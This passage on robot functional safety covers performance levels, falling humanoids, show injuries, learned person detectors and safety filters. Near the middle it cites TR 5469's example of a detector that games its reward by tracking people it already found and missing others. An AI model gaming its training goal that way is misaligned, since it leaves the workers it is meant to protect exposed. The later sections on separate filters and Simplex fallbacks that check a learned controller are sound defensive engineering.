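A performance level therefore combines a calculated failure rate with unquantified requirements. For a protective stop at level d, the hardware should fail dangerously less than once a century on average, and the developers must have followed the prescribed process. Nobody has shown that the stop will fail that rarely when all causes are counted. The software requirements contain nothing specific to artificial intelligence. A trained network fits the scheme poorly because it can miss a person without any broken part or identifiable programming mistake.

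### Default levels for robots

Designers of robot cells often do not need the risk graph, because a type-C standard such as ISO 10218 can set the levels itself. The 2011 edition required level d and category 3 for safety-related control functions across the board. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition has largely dropped this blanket rule. An informative annex in Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application, each with its own default:

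| Safety function | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Always | d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, which triggers a protective stop | Under certain conditions | d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Always | d or SIL 2 |

Part 1 has changed similarly. According to Nelson Shea, it required just a few safety functions in 2011 and now requires more than 20.

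The lower default for the emergency stop makes sense because it is a backup for when other protection has failed, while the worker at the bench relies on the protective stop all day. Level c is also the minimum in the separate standard for emergency stops. An emergency stop can reach a higher level at little extra cost if it uses the same circuits as the protective stop. In a paper-cutting machine that Hauke and colleagues analyse, the emergency stop reaches level e this way if the button has two-channel wiring.

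Without a blanket requirement for category 3, a designer could presumably also reach level d with a single, frequently tested channel. This may save money on simple functions. For the protective stop at the bench, testing every 0.6 seconds or providing the fast second shutdown route would use up much of the saving.

Designers who want a level other than the default have to carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment, following the instructions in Part 2. IBF Solutions notes that this means considerably more paperwork. The extra work is a reasonable deterrent to choosing a lower level to save money, but it could also discourage designers from choosing a higher one. The strict reading of the risk graph gave level e for the handover arm's protective stop, one level above the default. A designer who accepts level d avoids the extra assessment and may never consider whether that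 level is enough for a worker with half a second to react.

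## Robots that drive, balance or enter homes

The handover arm discussed so far is mounted on a bolted stand and works among trained adults, and stopping it makes it safe. A robot that drives or walks lacks some of these advantages, and one that works in a home or shopping mall also meets untrained people.

### A base that drives

Suppose the employer mounts the arm on a wheeled base so that it can fetch parts from a store. The laser scanner is now on the base, near the floor, and its protective field moves with it. A study group at the engineering association IEEE points out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and colleagues, 2025) that the person and the hazard then both move, so the designer has to calculate relative speed, stopping time and distance together.

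A loaded base usually brakes more gently than an arm. If it reacts in 0.2 s and then slows by 1 m/s every second, the distances are:

| Driving speed | Time to stop | Base's stopping distance | Walked by a person meanwhile, at 1.6 m/s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.23 m | 1.12 m | 1.35 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.2 s | 2.40 m | 3.52 m | 5.92 m |

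The totals leave out intrusion and measurement error. Doubling the speed from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s more than triples the base's stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A field that covers only the stopping distance protects someone standing still, but someone walking towards the base would reach it before it stopped. A field of almost 6 m would protect both people, but it would also stop the robot for nearly everyone in the aisle, so the base has to slow down where people walk.

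One fixed field cannot suit every speed, so the scanner has to switch between several. This makes the speed measurement part of the safety function. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 0.5 m/s when the base is moving at 1.0 m/s, the scanner may use the 0.23 m field, and the base will hit a standing person at nearly full speed. The field also has to shrink as the base approaches the bench to dock, because the bench would trigger a long field. Anyone standing between the base and the bench then depends on low speed and limited force for protection.

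Harder braking would shorten the field, but it can tip the robot over. A wheeled robot starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds g × d ÷ h, where g is 9.81 m/s², d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If the outstretched arm reduces d to 0.10 m and h is 0.6 m, the limit is about 1.6 m/s².

An outstretched arm can also hit a person before the scanner stops the base. Suppose the arm holds a part at chest height, 0.5 m ahead of the base, and the base drives at 1.0 m/s with a 0.70 m scanner field. When the scanner detects a person's legs at the edge of the field, the part is 0.20 m from the person's chest. The base covers that distance during its reaction time, so the part hits the person at full speed. The integrator can lengthen the field by the overhang or have the arm fold before the base drives. Folding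 adds time to every trip, and a safety function has to confirm that the arm has folded.

For a mobile robot with an arm, ISO 3691-4 applies to the driving and ISO 10218 to the arm. An assessor who followed each standard separately might accept 1.0 m/s for both the base and the arm, although a gripper reaching forwards from the moving base would then travel at 2.0 m/s. The US standard R15.08 treats the combination as one machine, a "Type C" industrial mobile robot. It also requires stable operation during travel, but the IEEE group found that it addresses only one cause of instability, a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base.

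### Why cutting the power stops being safe

A dynamically stable robot needs active control to stay upright. Most such robots have legs, but some balance on wheels. If a safety controller cuts the power, as it would for a serious fault in a fixed arm, the robot may fall. Even if brakes lock its joints, it can topple if it is in the middle of a step.

The energy of a fall is easy to estimate. A robot of 80 kg with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor holds

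E = m × g × h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 706 J

At the chest limit for transient contact, 280 N, tissue modelled as a spring of 25 N/mm stores 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) = 1.6 J. The fall involves about 450 times that energy.

The 706 J is an upper bound on the energy a person could receive from the fall. The robot releases all of it only if its centre of mass drops to the floor, and the floor and the robot's own joints absorb much of it. A person standing nearby would also be hit early in the fall. If the robot is 1.8 m tall and topples stiffly, its head hits a person 0.9 m away when the robot has tilted by 30 degrees. By then the robot has released 95 J, and if its mass is evenly spread, its head is moving at about 2.7 m/s. The 95 J is still 60 times the energy at the chest limit, and the blow lands at about face height. The contact limit marks the onset of pain, so this ratio does not measure how bad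 the injury would be. A toddler on the floor or a worker kneeling beside the robot would be hit near the end of the fall, when the robot is moving fastest.

The IEEE group gives an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg for current humanoids, almost all of which have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Walking slowly does little to reduce the energy of a fall. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). At that speed an 80 kg robot has only 10 J of kinetic energy, but its 706 J of potential energy is unchanged. Even without a fall, a robot that walks into someone's chest at 0.5 m/s could exceed the 280 N limit. The spring model gives about 408 N if the robot's whole mass is behind the contact.

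### Other ways to stop

The German company Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to collapse in a controlled way. Founder David Reger told the Wall Street Journal, in a July 2026 story carried by Mint, that the robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it cannot, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This keeps the fall within a small area, but the same energy must still be absorbed, and a pet or child beneath the robot would be in more danger than one beside it. The collapse also relies on the remaining joints working just after one has failed.

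Sitting or kneeling is gentler because lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 m reduces the stored energy to 314 J. A robot sitting squarely on the floor may not fall when the power goes off. However, if sitting down takes 2 s, a person can walk 3.2 m before the robot has finished, so the robot has to start while the person is still farther away than that. It also needs enough reserve power to sit down when the main battery fails.

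A robot can instead keep its power on and stand still with both feet on the ground. This lets it resume work most quickly and resembles the category 2 stop of a fixed arm. But the balance controller then becomes part of the safety function, and it may be the part that has failed. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that a humanoid began thrashing during a test because badly tuned software was trying to rebalance it, and that it stopped only when someone cut the power. Futurism reports that in early 2026 another humanoid fell during a show and kept moving its limbs on the ground, hitting a man in the nose. A robot that keeps its power on to avoid falling therefore needs to reliably detect when it has fallen, because cutting the power is then usually the better choice.

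Keeping people away from the robot avoids relying on its balance. The IEEE group gives an example, not a proposed rule, of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, adjusted for the direction in which it is moving. When a person comes near, the robot would stand still in a pose from which it would fall away from them, though there may be no such pose if people are on both sides. The zone also has to allow for the person's approach. If a 1.8 m robot needs 1 s to stop stepping, it has to detect a walking person at least 3.4 m away, even before counting its own travel. Keeping people out of a circle of that radius takes up 36 m² of floor and prevents them from taking a part from the robot's hand. Humanoids made by the American company Agility already work in an auto-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage.

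Some manufacturers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". A low centre of mass does make a robot harder to tip, as the tipping formula shows, but a wheeled robot with long arms can still tip if it brakes hard while holding something heavy at full reach. It also cannot climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons for building legs. On a flat factory floor, wheels look like the better choice unless the robot must step over things.

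The IEEE group sorts such responses into five levels. At level 0 the robot cuts power immediately, at level 1 it brakes, at level 2 it curls up, and at level 3 it looks at its surroundings, chooses a safe state and moves to it. At level 4 the robot always moves so that losing power would endanger nobody nearby. Only level 4 does not depend on something working after the fault. It is presumably also the most restrictive level, since a robot that leans over a worker to pass a part could not meet it.

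### What the standards for balancing robots lack

ISO began work on a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the US Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they hoped to publish in about May 2028. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into an application, so employers may have to wait longer for guidance on a complete workplace.

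The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out homes, medical uses and robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote control. It still fills a gap because, as ISO explains in its proposal, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

The requirements will be hard to write because the usual measure of reliability is poorly suited to balance. A performance level limits dangerous failures per hour, but a strong push or a loose floor tile can topple a robot even when no part of it has failed. The IEEE group argues that a success rate describes balance better. A robot that stumbles once an hour and recovers 99.9% of the time falls about once every 1,000 hours, whereas a safety function at performance level d must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The two rates are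 not strictly comparable, because many falls would hurt nobody, but a 99.9% recovery rate could still be far too low for work beside people.

In September 2025 the IEEE group found no published test method for the balance of humanoids. It proposed tests in which a robot would stand on slopes while someone pushes it, walk over uneven ground, carry loads, handle objects, recover from a fall and work in contact with a person. The measurements would include the largest push the robot withstands, the number of falls and the force of impact. A year later Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. This fills part of the gap, but a robot that climbs stairs well could still fall toward a person behind it.

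Tests also cover only the situations someone has chosen. The IEEE group acknowledges that the possible combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write, and that nobody has proved that good test results carry over to real work. It also wants controllers to predict a loss of balance during operation, so the robot can change its plan before it becomes unstable. It suggests soft contact points, air bags and overhead gantries that hold the robot up. Gantries are the most dependable of these, but they confine the robot to the area under their rails.

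### Untrained people, children and pets

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots in homes. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. The standard calls for designs that minimise overturning and falling, but it refers to wheelchair standards for tests, and wheelchairs do not balance by stepping.

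The revision widens the scope to service robots in both personal and commercial use, but it has moved slowly. National bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as awaiting approval. No later notice of publication has appeared, so the 2014 edition seems to remain in force. ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, a separate standard with requirements common to industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

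In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the revision because it covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee is most concerned about hazards that arise because the person and the robot react to each other, which testing the robot alone would not reveal. For example, a robot in a narrow hallway might slow down to let an older person pass, the person might hesitate because the robot has slowed, and each might keep responding to the other.

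The complaint about enforcement is weaker than the other two, because enforcing safety rules is normally a job for law, not a technical standard. ISO also says the revision uses the conditions of physical contact to formulate requirements, so it may cover contact. The objection is strongest for behaviour, where two manufacturers could follow the same process and reach very different conclusions about what is safe in a hallway.

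Jae-Seong Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, and notes that older adults, often the intended users, are not systematically included in the working groups. The approach speeds in ISO 13855 and the contact limits do not cover young children either, although a robot arm at the height of an adult's hip may be level with a small child's face. A cat can lie below a scanner's beam, or walk through it so often that the owner switches the scanner off. An employer can keep children and pets out of a factory, but a home robot that works only when they are absent would be much less useful. Until there are limits for children and pets, makers of home robots have good reason to prefer light arms, low speeds and bases that cannot fall. These choices still do not remove open-ended hazards such as the lamp cord around the pitcher.

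### Injuries at shows and restaurants

In the Journal's story of July 2026, makers of humanoids said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots. A month later, Chinese newspapers reported an injury from the previous November. A humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while a kindergarten class was watching it. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, and her family says she may need surgery for the scar, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. Such an injury would probably keep an adult off work for more than two days, which is enough for ISO guidance to class it as serious. The makers may not have known about it in July, but their statement is no longer good evidence that humanoids have not seriously hurt anyone.

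The accident did not require a failure of balance or artificial intelligence. In the mother's account of the museum's video, reported in Ziniu News' *5岁女童被机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the robot approached under an operator's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun while the girl stood still. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and that the robot was still in a training phase. The mother said there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody watching the children. According to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the company that ran the robot said Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, had made it.

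ISO 25785-1 would probably not have applied even if it had existed, because the public was present and a person was steering the robot remotely. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is also a poor fit because it covers personal care robots, which would not normally include a robot that performs martial arts.

A similar accident followed on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, where a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial arts show. The AI Incident Database lists the robot as allegedly a Unitree G1. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that there were calls for buffer zones at such shows. China Newsweek found that this show had no solid barrier either.

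Huang Nan, who manages operations at another amusement park, told China Newsweek that anyone who can afford a robot can start putting on shows. Huang's park clears people away before large movements and has an operator and a safety attendant at each show, but these precautions are voluntary. A barrier would cost little compared with the robot. The barrier's distance from the robot should allow for the robot's reach, or its height if it might fall, plus how far it can step before someone stops it. At the museum, a line just beyond the leg's reach would have been too close, because the robot stepped forward before it kicked.

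In the best-known American case, a dancing humanoid at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struck a table and sent chopsticks flying, with no reported injuries. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that three employees had to restrain the robot, which kept marching in place while they held it. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, reports that, according to an employee, someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. If so, the robot was working as commanded, but in a space too small for it. The staff eventually switched it off, but people who have to restrain a moving robot before they can turn it off are within reach of its arms and would be underneath it if it fell.

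## Deciding what a learned component may do

A robot that drives through aisles has to find people over an area much larger than a single bench. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, but it misses a hand that reaches over the bench and reacts to a trolley as it would to a person. A camera with a learned person detector could reduce both errors. If the employer mounts one above the handover arm, they must decide whether the detector may only help plan the arm's path or may also trigger the protective stop.

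The argument against letting a learned component trigger the stop rests on six claims. All six are at least partly true, but some have better answers than others.

### No specification and no readable logic

A programmer writes a conventional safety function from a specification, and a tester can check the function against each statement in that specification. The developer of a person detector supplies labelled images instead. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reprints the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour back to. If the images show no kneeling workers, the detector may never learn to detect them, and nobody will be able to find the gap by reading a document.

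The training goal is a poor substitute for a specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that earns a reward for detecting people in a camera sweep. It could learn to follow the people it has already found and miss critical events elsewhere.

The best reply is that engineers can specify the conditions in which the detector must work, even if nobody can define a person completely. For the handover arm, the list might begin like this:

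| Requirement | At the bench | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range | At least 1.19 m from the arm, in every direction | The separation distance, which grows to 1.71 m if the network adds 0.2 s |
| Posture | Standing, bending, kneeling, lying, reaching | A worker may kneel to pick up a dropped part |
| Clothing | Dark overalls, reflective vests, hoods, gloves | Training images may show mostly ordinary clothes |
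| Partial occlusion | A forearm or hand with the rest of the body hidden | A pallet or the arm itself can block the view |
| Delay | A limit on the slowest response, not the average | Every extra 0.1 s adds 26 cm to the distance |

Developers can then check whether their data cover the list. Five postures, four kinds of clothing, four degrees of occlusion, three distances and three kinds of lighting give 720 combinations. For moderately demanding uses, TR 5469 suggests covering every pair of values among the conditions that matter most for risk, and 25 well-chosen combinations are enough for that. But a detector might fail only when three conditions coincide, such as a kneeling worker in dark overalls behind a pallet, so the most demanding uses may need to cover every set of three values. Like any hazard list, this one can also omit conditions that nobody thought of.

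The second claim is that nobody can review a neural network's logic. A reviewer can trace why a conventional program stopped the arm, but a network's behaviour depends on many numerical parameters that are often too complex for people to analyse. Corrections are also hard to check. If developers retrain a detector with added images of kneeling workers, its response to standing workers may change too.

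Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision, help somewhat, since they might reveal that a detector responds to orange vests instead of people. However, TR 5469 warns that explaining a network's middle layers does not justify trusting it, because the unexplained layers can undermine the explanation. A stronger reply is that engineers read code to find errors, so good enough test results could make up for logic nobody can read. The case for the detector then depends almost entirely on testing.

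### Errors in healthy hardware

The third claim is that a detector can miss a worker even when every part works and the developers followed their process. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Engineers distinguish a fault from a performance limitation, where a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A detector with a broken camera has a fault, while one that runs exactly as trained but overlooks a kneeling worker has a performance limitation. A new camera of the same type fixes the fault, but the limitation calls for better training data, another kind of sensor or a narrower use.

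Conventional machines also have performance limitations, which is the best reply to the third claim. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for the robot's load.

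The limits of a trained network are much harder to state in advance than those of a laser scanner, and often nobody knows about one until the network fails. For a scanner, an engineer can state limits such as the height of its beam and the smallest object it detects, and then choose a distance or a second sensor to suit.

At level d, the protective stop must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. With one handover a minute, people approach the robot 60 million times in that period. Such a failure leaves the next person to approach unprotected, so a detector held to the same standard could miss only roughly one approach in 60 million. A detector that missed one in 100,000 would miss someone about every 1,700 hours, or about once a year on a single shift. Many misses would hurt nobody because the arm would be elsewhere, but the same is true of hardware failures.

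Detection benchmarks usually count misses per image, which cannot be converted directly into misses per approach. Misses in consecutive images are not independent, because a worker who is hard to see in one image usually looks much the same 35 milliseconds later. A detector that misses 1% of images will therefore miss three in a row more often than the one time in a million that independence would imply. Waiting for the third image also adds 70 milliseconds, which lengthens the separation distance by 18 cm.

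### Shared errors, false confidence and changing surroundings

Two copies of the same network make the same mistake when they receive the same image, so a second channel running the same network protects against a computer fault but not against the network's failure to detect a person.

Developers can train two different networks instead. Suppose each misses 1% of approaches. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same approach once in 10,000. If a tenth of each network's misses came from situations that are hard for both, such as a worker in deep shadow, both would miss about one in 900. TR 5469 recommends making the channels differ in as many ways as possible, including the development team, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Different sensors probably help most, because even very different networks cannot detect a worker the camera did not capture.

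The fifth claim concerns confidence scores. When a detector reports a person with a score of 0.95, that means a 95% probability only if someone has checked and adjusted the detector's scores against real results. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and that small changes to an image can be enough to cause this. Scores are even less useful when the detector misses a person, because it may give a worker it does not recognise a score as low as it gives an empty floor.

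A separate monitor can check whether an image resembles the training data and stop the arm if it does not. This should work well for a fogged lens or a dark room. A worker kneeling in normal light is a harder case, because most of the image still resembles the training data. According to TR 5469, simple limits on the input are unlikely to catch such cases.

A detector can perform worse when its surroundings change. Winter jackets, new lamps or a replacement camera can make the images differ from those used in training, which is called data drift. In concept drift, the images stay the same but the right answer changes. For example, if someone speeds up the arm, a distance the network learned to treat as safe may no longer be safe.

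This claim has the best answer, at least for a fixed bench. The developers can freeze the network before delivery so that it stops learning. The employer controls the lamps, the camera and the work clothes, and can treat any change to them as a change to the cell that requires a new check. Nobody has such control over the surroundings of a robot that drives between buildings or works in homes.

The claims about healthy hardware and shared errors are the hardest to answer. They mean that neither a calculated performance level nor a duplicate channel is enough to justify a learned protective function, though they do not rule one out.

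### Outside, advising or inside

The simplest choice is to keep the learned component outside the safety function and leave the protective stop to the scanner. The same arrangement suits learned controllers, which are still far from meeting industrial requirements. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. They produced the ratings with help from a language model and checked them against expert judgements. Their method was deliberately conservative, so it may have rated some models too low.

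A component that advises the safety function can signal it to slow or stop the robot, but can never permit a movement that the scanner would block. If the component misses a hazard, the scanner still protects the worker, and a false alarm only causes a delay. The exception is a balancing robot, which could fall if it stops unnecessarily.

The component can also advise people. National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* describes systems that warn employees who enter a restricted area. The article cautions that basic safety practices can slip if employees assume "the system will catch it". Human supervision also has limits. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because they have not noticed the black ice.

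Inside the safety function, the detector itself decides whether the arm stops. TR 5469 makes finer distinctions with its usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | The detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks the scanner window for dirt and reports it |
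| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the stopping rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner influences how often people trigger the scanner |
| D | Outside and isolated, with no effect on the safety function | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

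The difference between levels C and D is easy to overlook. A learned planner that keeps steering the arm towards people leaves the protective stop working but triggers it more often. If each stop cuts motor power, the contactors wear out sooner. To reach level D, the designer has to isolate the planner and control its behaviour so that it has no such effect.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple linear function with parameters set by an engineer. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can fill the gap. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report appeared. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained model more likely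 belongs to Class II or III.

At level D, designers can use existing methods whatever the class. At every other level, they need an additional set of requirements for Class II and have no recognised solution for Class III. To argue that the person detector belongs in Class II, a developer would have to show that methods such as data coverage, monitoring and testing together reduce the risk enough. The scheme does not set a maximum miss rate, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same detector.

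A manufacturer cannot claim compliance with TR 5469, because it contains only guidance and no mandatory requirements. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes the report as a foundation for its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In May 2024, ISO and IEC split that project from a single document into separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, manufacturers are meant to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards.

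All three parts were apparently still in development at the last report. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and no later stage of any part has appeared. Carmakers already have ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), published in December 2024. A robot maker can borrow ideas from it, but it does not cover robot arms.

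### Pairing a learned camera with a certified sensor

If either sensor can stop the arm, a person is in danger only when both fail to detect them. For someone who walks up to the bench, the certified scanner alone provides the reliability that level d requires, so the designer does not need to count the camera's added protection.

The scanner and camera together give less protection to a worker who leans over the bench. Only the camera can detect the worker's hand, so the learned detector has no backup for this hazard. The integrator can increase the scanner's distance to allow for a full reach, or add a certified 3D sensor above the bench.

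A 3D sensor measures the distance to surfaces throughout a volume. The safety controller can stop the arm for any unexpected object in the protected space, so the sensor does not have to recognise a person. This means nobody has to specify what a person looks like, but the arm will also stop for a carton or a trolley.

Employers may then want the camera's learned detector to cancel unnecessary stops, so that the arm keeps moving when the detector classifies an object as a carton. This makes the detector part of the safety function, because its mistakes now remove the protection of the certified 3D sensor. If it mistook one person in 1,000 for a carton, the arm would fail to stop for someone about every 17 hours, however reliable the 3D sensor was.

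A safer compromise would let the camera's classification permit only slow movement. If the arm hands parts over well above the bench and carries nothing sharp, a safety function could limit its speed to 0.54 m/s, the figure from the chest calculation. If a person were then misclassified as a carton, the arm might bump them, but within the current force limit. The employer would avoid some full stops, and the worker's safety would depend on the speed limit instead of the detector.

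Different sensors can still fail together. Steam or dust can blind a camera and an optical 3D sensor at the same time, a forklift can knock over the post that holds both, and a fault in a shared power supply can shut both down. The integrator therefore has to check the sensors for common causes of failure, just as for a pair of contactors.

### The Shanghai prototype

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Shanghai that puts the learned detector inside the safety function. The prototype uses two identical low-cost computers, each with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, and is intended to meet category 3 and performance level d. Each computer detects people in camera images, calculates their distance from the robot, and triggers a stop if someone enters the danger zone. The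 computers also exchange regular signals and monitor each other's voltages.

A language model helped turn the text of ISO 13849 into a stopping rule, but it is not used while the robot is running. Under TR 5469, the language model would be at level B1 and the person detector at A1.

The team measured the time from camera to safety output over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker and one with several workers. The average was 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the slowest response took 57.66 milliseconds. The slowest response would fit within the 100-millisecond reaction time assumed for the handover arm if the arm's own controller needed no more than the remaining 42 milliseconds. But 10,000 cycles last only about six minutes at the average speed, so the test could easily have missed rarer, longer delays.

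Huang and colleagues also tested the system by introducing faults. It detected a stalled neural processor in about 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a lost signal from the other computer in 52. Detecting a sensor fault took about 2 seconds, because the team had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, and the other computer can protect them only if it still receives good images. A computer needs about 40 seconds to restart after the more severe faults, and a second fault during the restart could leave the worker unprotected.

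The stopping rule has a more serious weakness. It multiplies the highest relative speed by the time to the safety output, then adds one and a half times the robot's braking distance. For the handover arm this gives

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.38 m

The standard separation formula gives 0.78 m with the same response time, even before adding intrusion and measurement error. Most of the difference comes from the 0.48 m that a person walks while the arm brakes. The rule allows for this only through the extra half of the braking distance, less than 8 cm. The rule may fall short because the team started from ISO 13849, while the separation formula is in ISO 10218-2. Even two perfectly reliable computers would stop the arm too late if both applied this rule.

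In the experiments, cheap hardware ran a person detector quickly on two channels and caught several kinds of hardware fault. The paper reports no miss rate, even for the partly hidden worker, so the results do not show that the detector finds people reliably enough. Huang and colleagues also give no calculated failure rate for the two channels, which a claim of level d would need. They describe the work as a path towards level d and do not claim full certification.

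In separate tests on a larger computer, the team tried to recognise unusual objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is equal to guessing, the average score was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour. One set of objects scored only 0.45. Results like these might support a warning to a supervisor, but they are much too weak for a protective stop.

### Sceptics and suppliers

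EHS Today takes a firmly sceptical position, arguing that AI may guide a robot but a separate system with defined, verifiable logic must decide when the robot stops. That system has to work even when the navigation software misreads its surroundings or fails. The article compares a navigation error in a 3,000-pound vehicle to a chatbot inventing a fact. The comparison is loose, since a detector that overlooks a person fails in a different way, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because a simple scanner with known limits is easier to justify than a neural network whose limits are unknown.

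The weakness of this position is that simple logic may lack information it needs. The bear repellent accident shows this, although EHS Today uses it to argue for assessing each site before installation. A system that monitors only distance and speed could not detect that a can was pressurised. It would also stop for every carton, which gives workers a reason to bypass it.

Suppliers emphasise the value of that extra information. In the Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia describes a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. Goel wants the robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" to communicate often. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of Fort Robotics, describes giving a robot information about a person's location and pose that is reliable enough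 for safety decisions.

A robot with more context could be both safer and more productive, for instance if it recognised that a worker was about to lean over the bench. But frequent communication also creates more ways for errors in the functional software to reach the safety software. Neither executive gives a miss rate or a performance level in the story, so it offers no evidence that these products meet the standard the sceptics demand, and an independent assessor would need much more than a description of the system.

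The two sides disagree most about whether a learned component may let a robot continue. Few sceptics would object to a learned detector that can only add stops, provided that stopping is safe and the certified scanner still works without the detector. On current evidence, a detector limited in this way is the better choice for the handover arm. A supplier who wants the detector to cancel stops should publish how often it misses people per approach, with separate results for kneeling, partly hidden and darkly dressed workers.

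## Constraining a learned controller with a safety filter

A learned component can also choose the arm's motions. Suppose the employer replaces the handover arm's planner with a vision-language-action model. Nobody can review the model's logic or test every motion it might produce, but a much smaller program, called a **safety filter**, can check each command before it reaches the motors. The filter passes on safe commands and changes or blocks the rest. It needs the command, the state of the arm and the position of anyone nearby, but no information about how the model works.

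Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that this check must be separate from the learned model, so that no command can bypass it. Training can make safe behaviour more common, but real-world training data rarely include catastrophic failures. Without a separate check, nothing stops the command if the model responds badly to an unfamiliar situation. The argument is strong for limits that a filter can calculate, such as distance, speed and energy, but it doesn't extend to dangers that depend on what an object is, such as handing someone a knife.

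### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Many times a second, decision logic checks whether the simple controller could still keep people safe if it took over one cycle later. The complex controller stays in charge if the check passes, and otherwise the simple one takes over immediately.

On the handover arm, the fallback can be braking. Suppose the arm has to stop at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. At 1.0 m/s, it travels 0.10 m before the brakes act and 0.15 m while braking. If the logic runs every 0.1 s, the arm can travel another 0.10 m between checks, so the logic has to switch to braking at the first check that finds the arm within 0.85 m of the person. Until then, the learned model may command anything. The designer has to verify the brakes, the sensing and the switching rule, but not the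 model.

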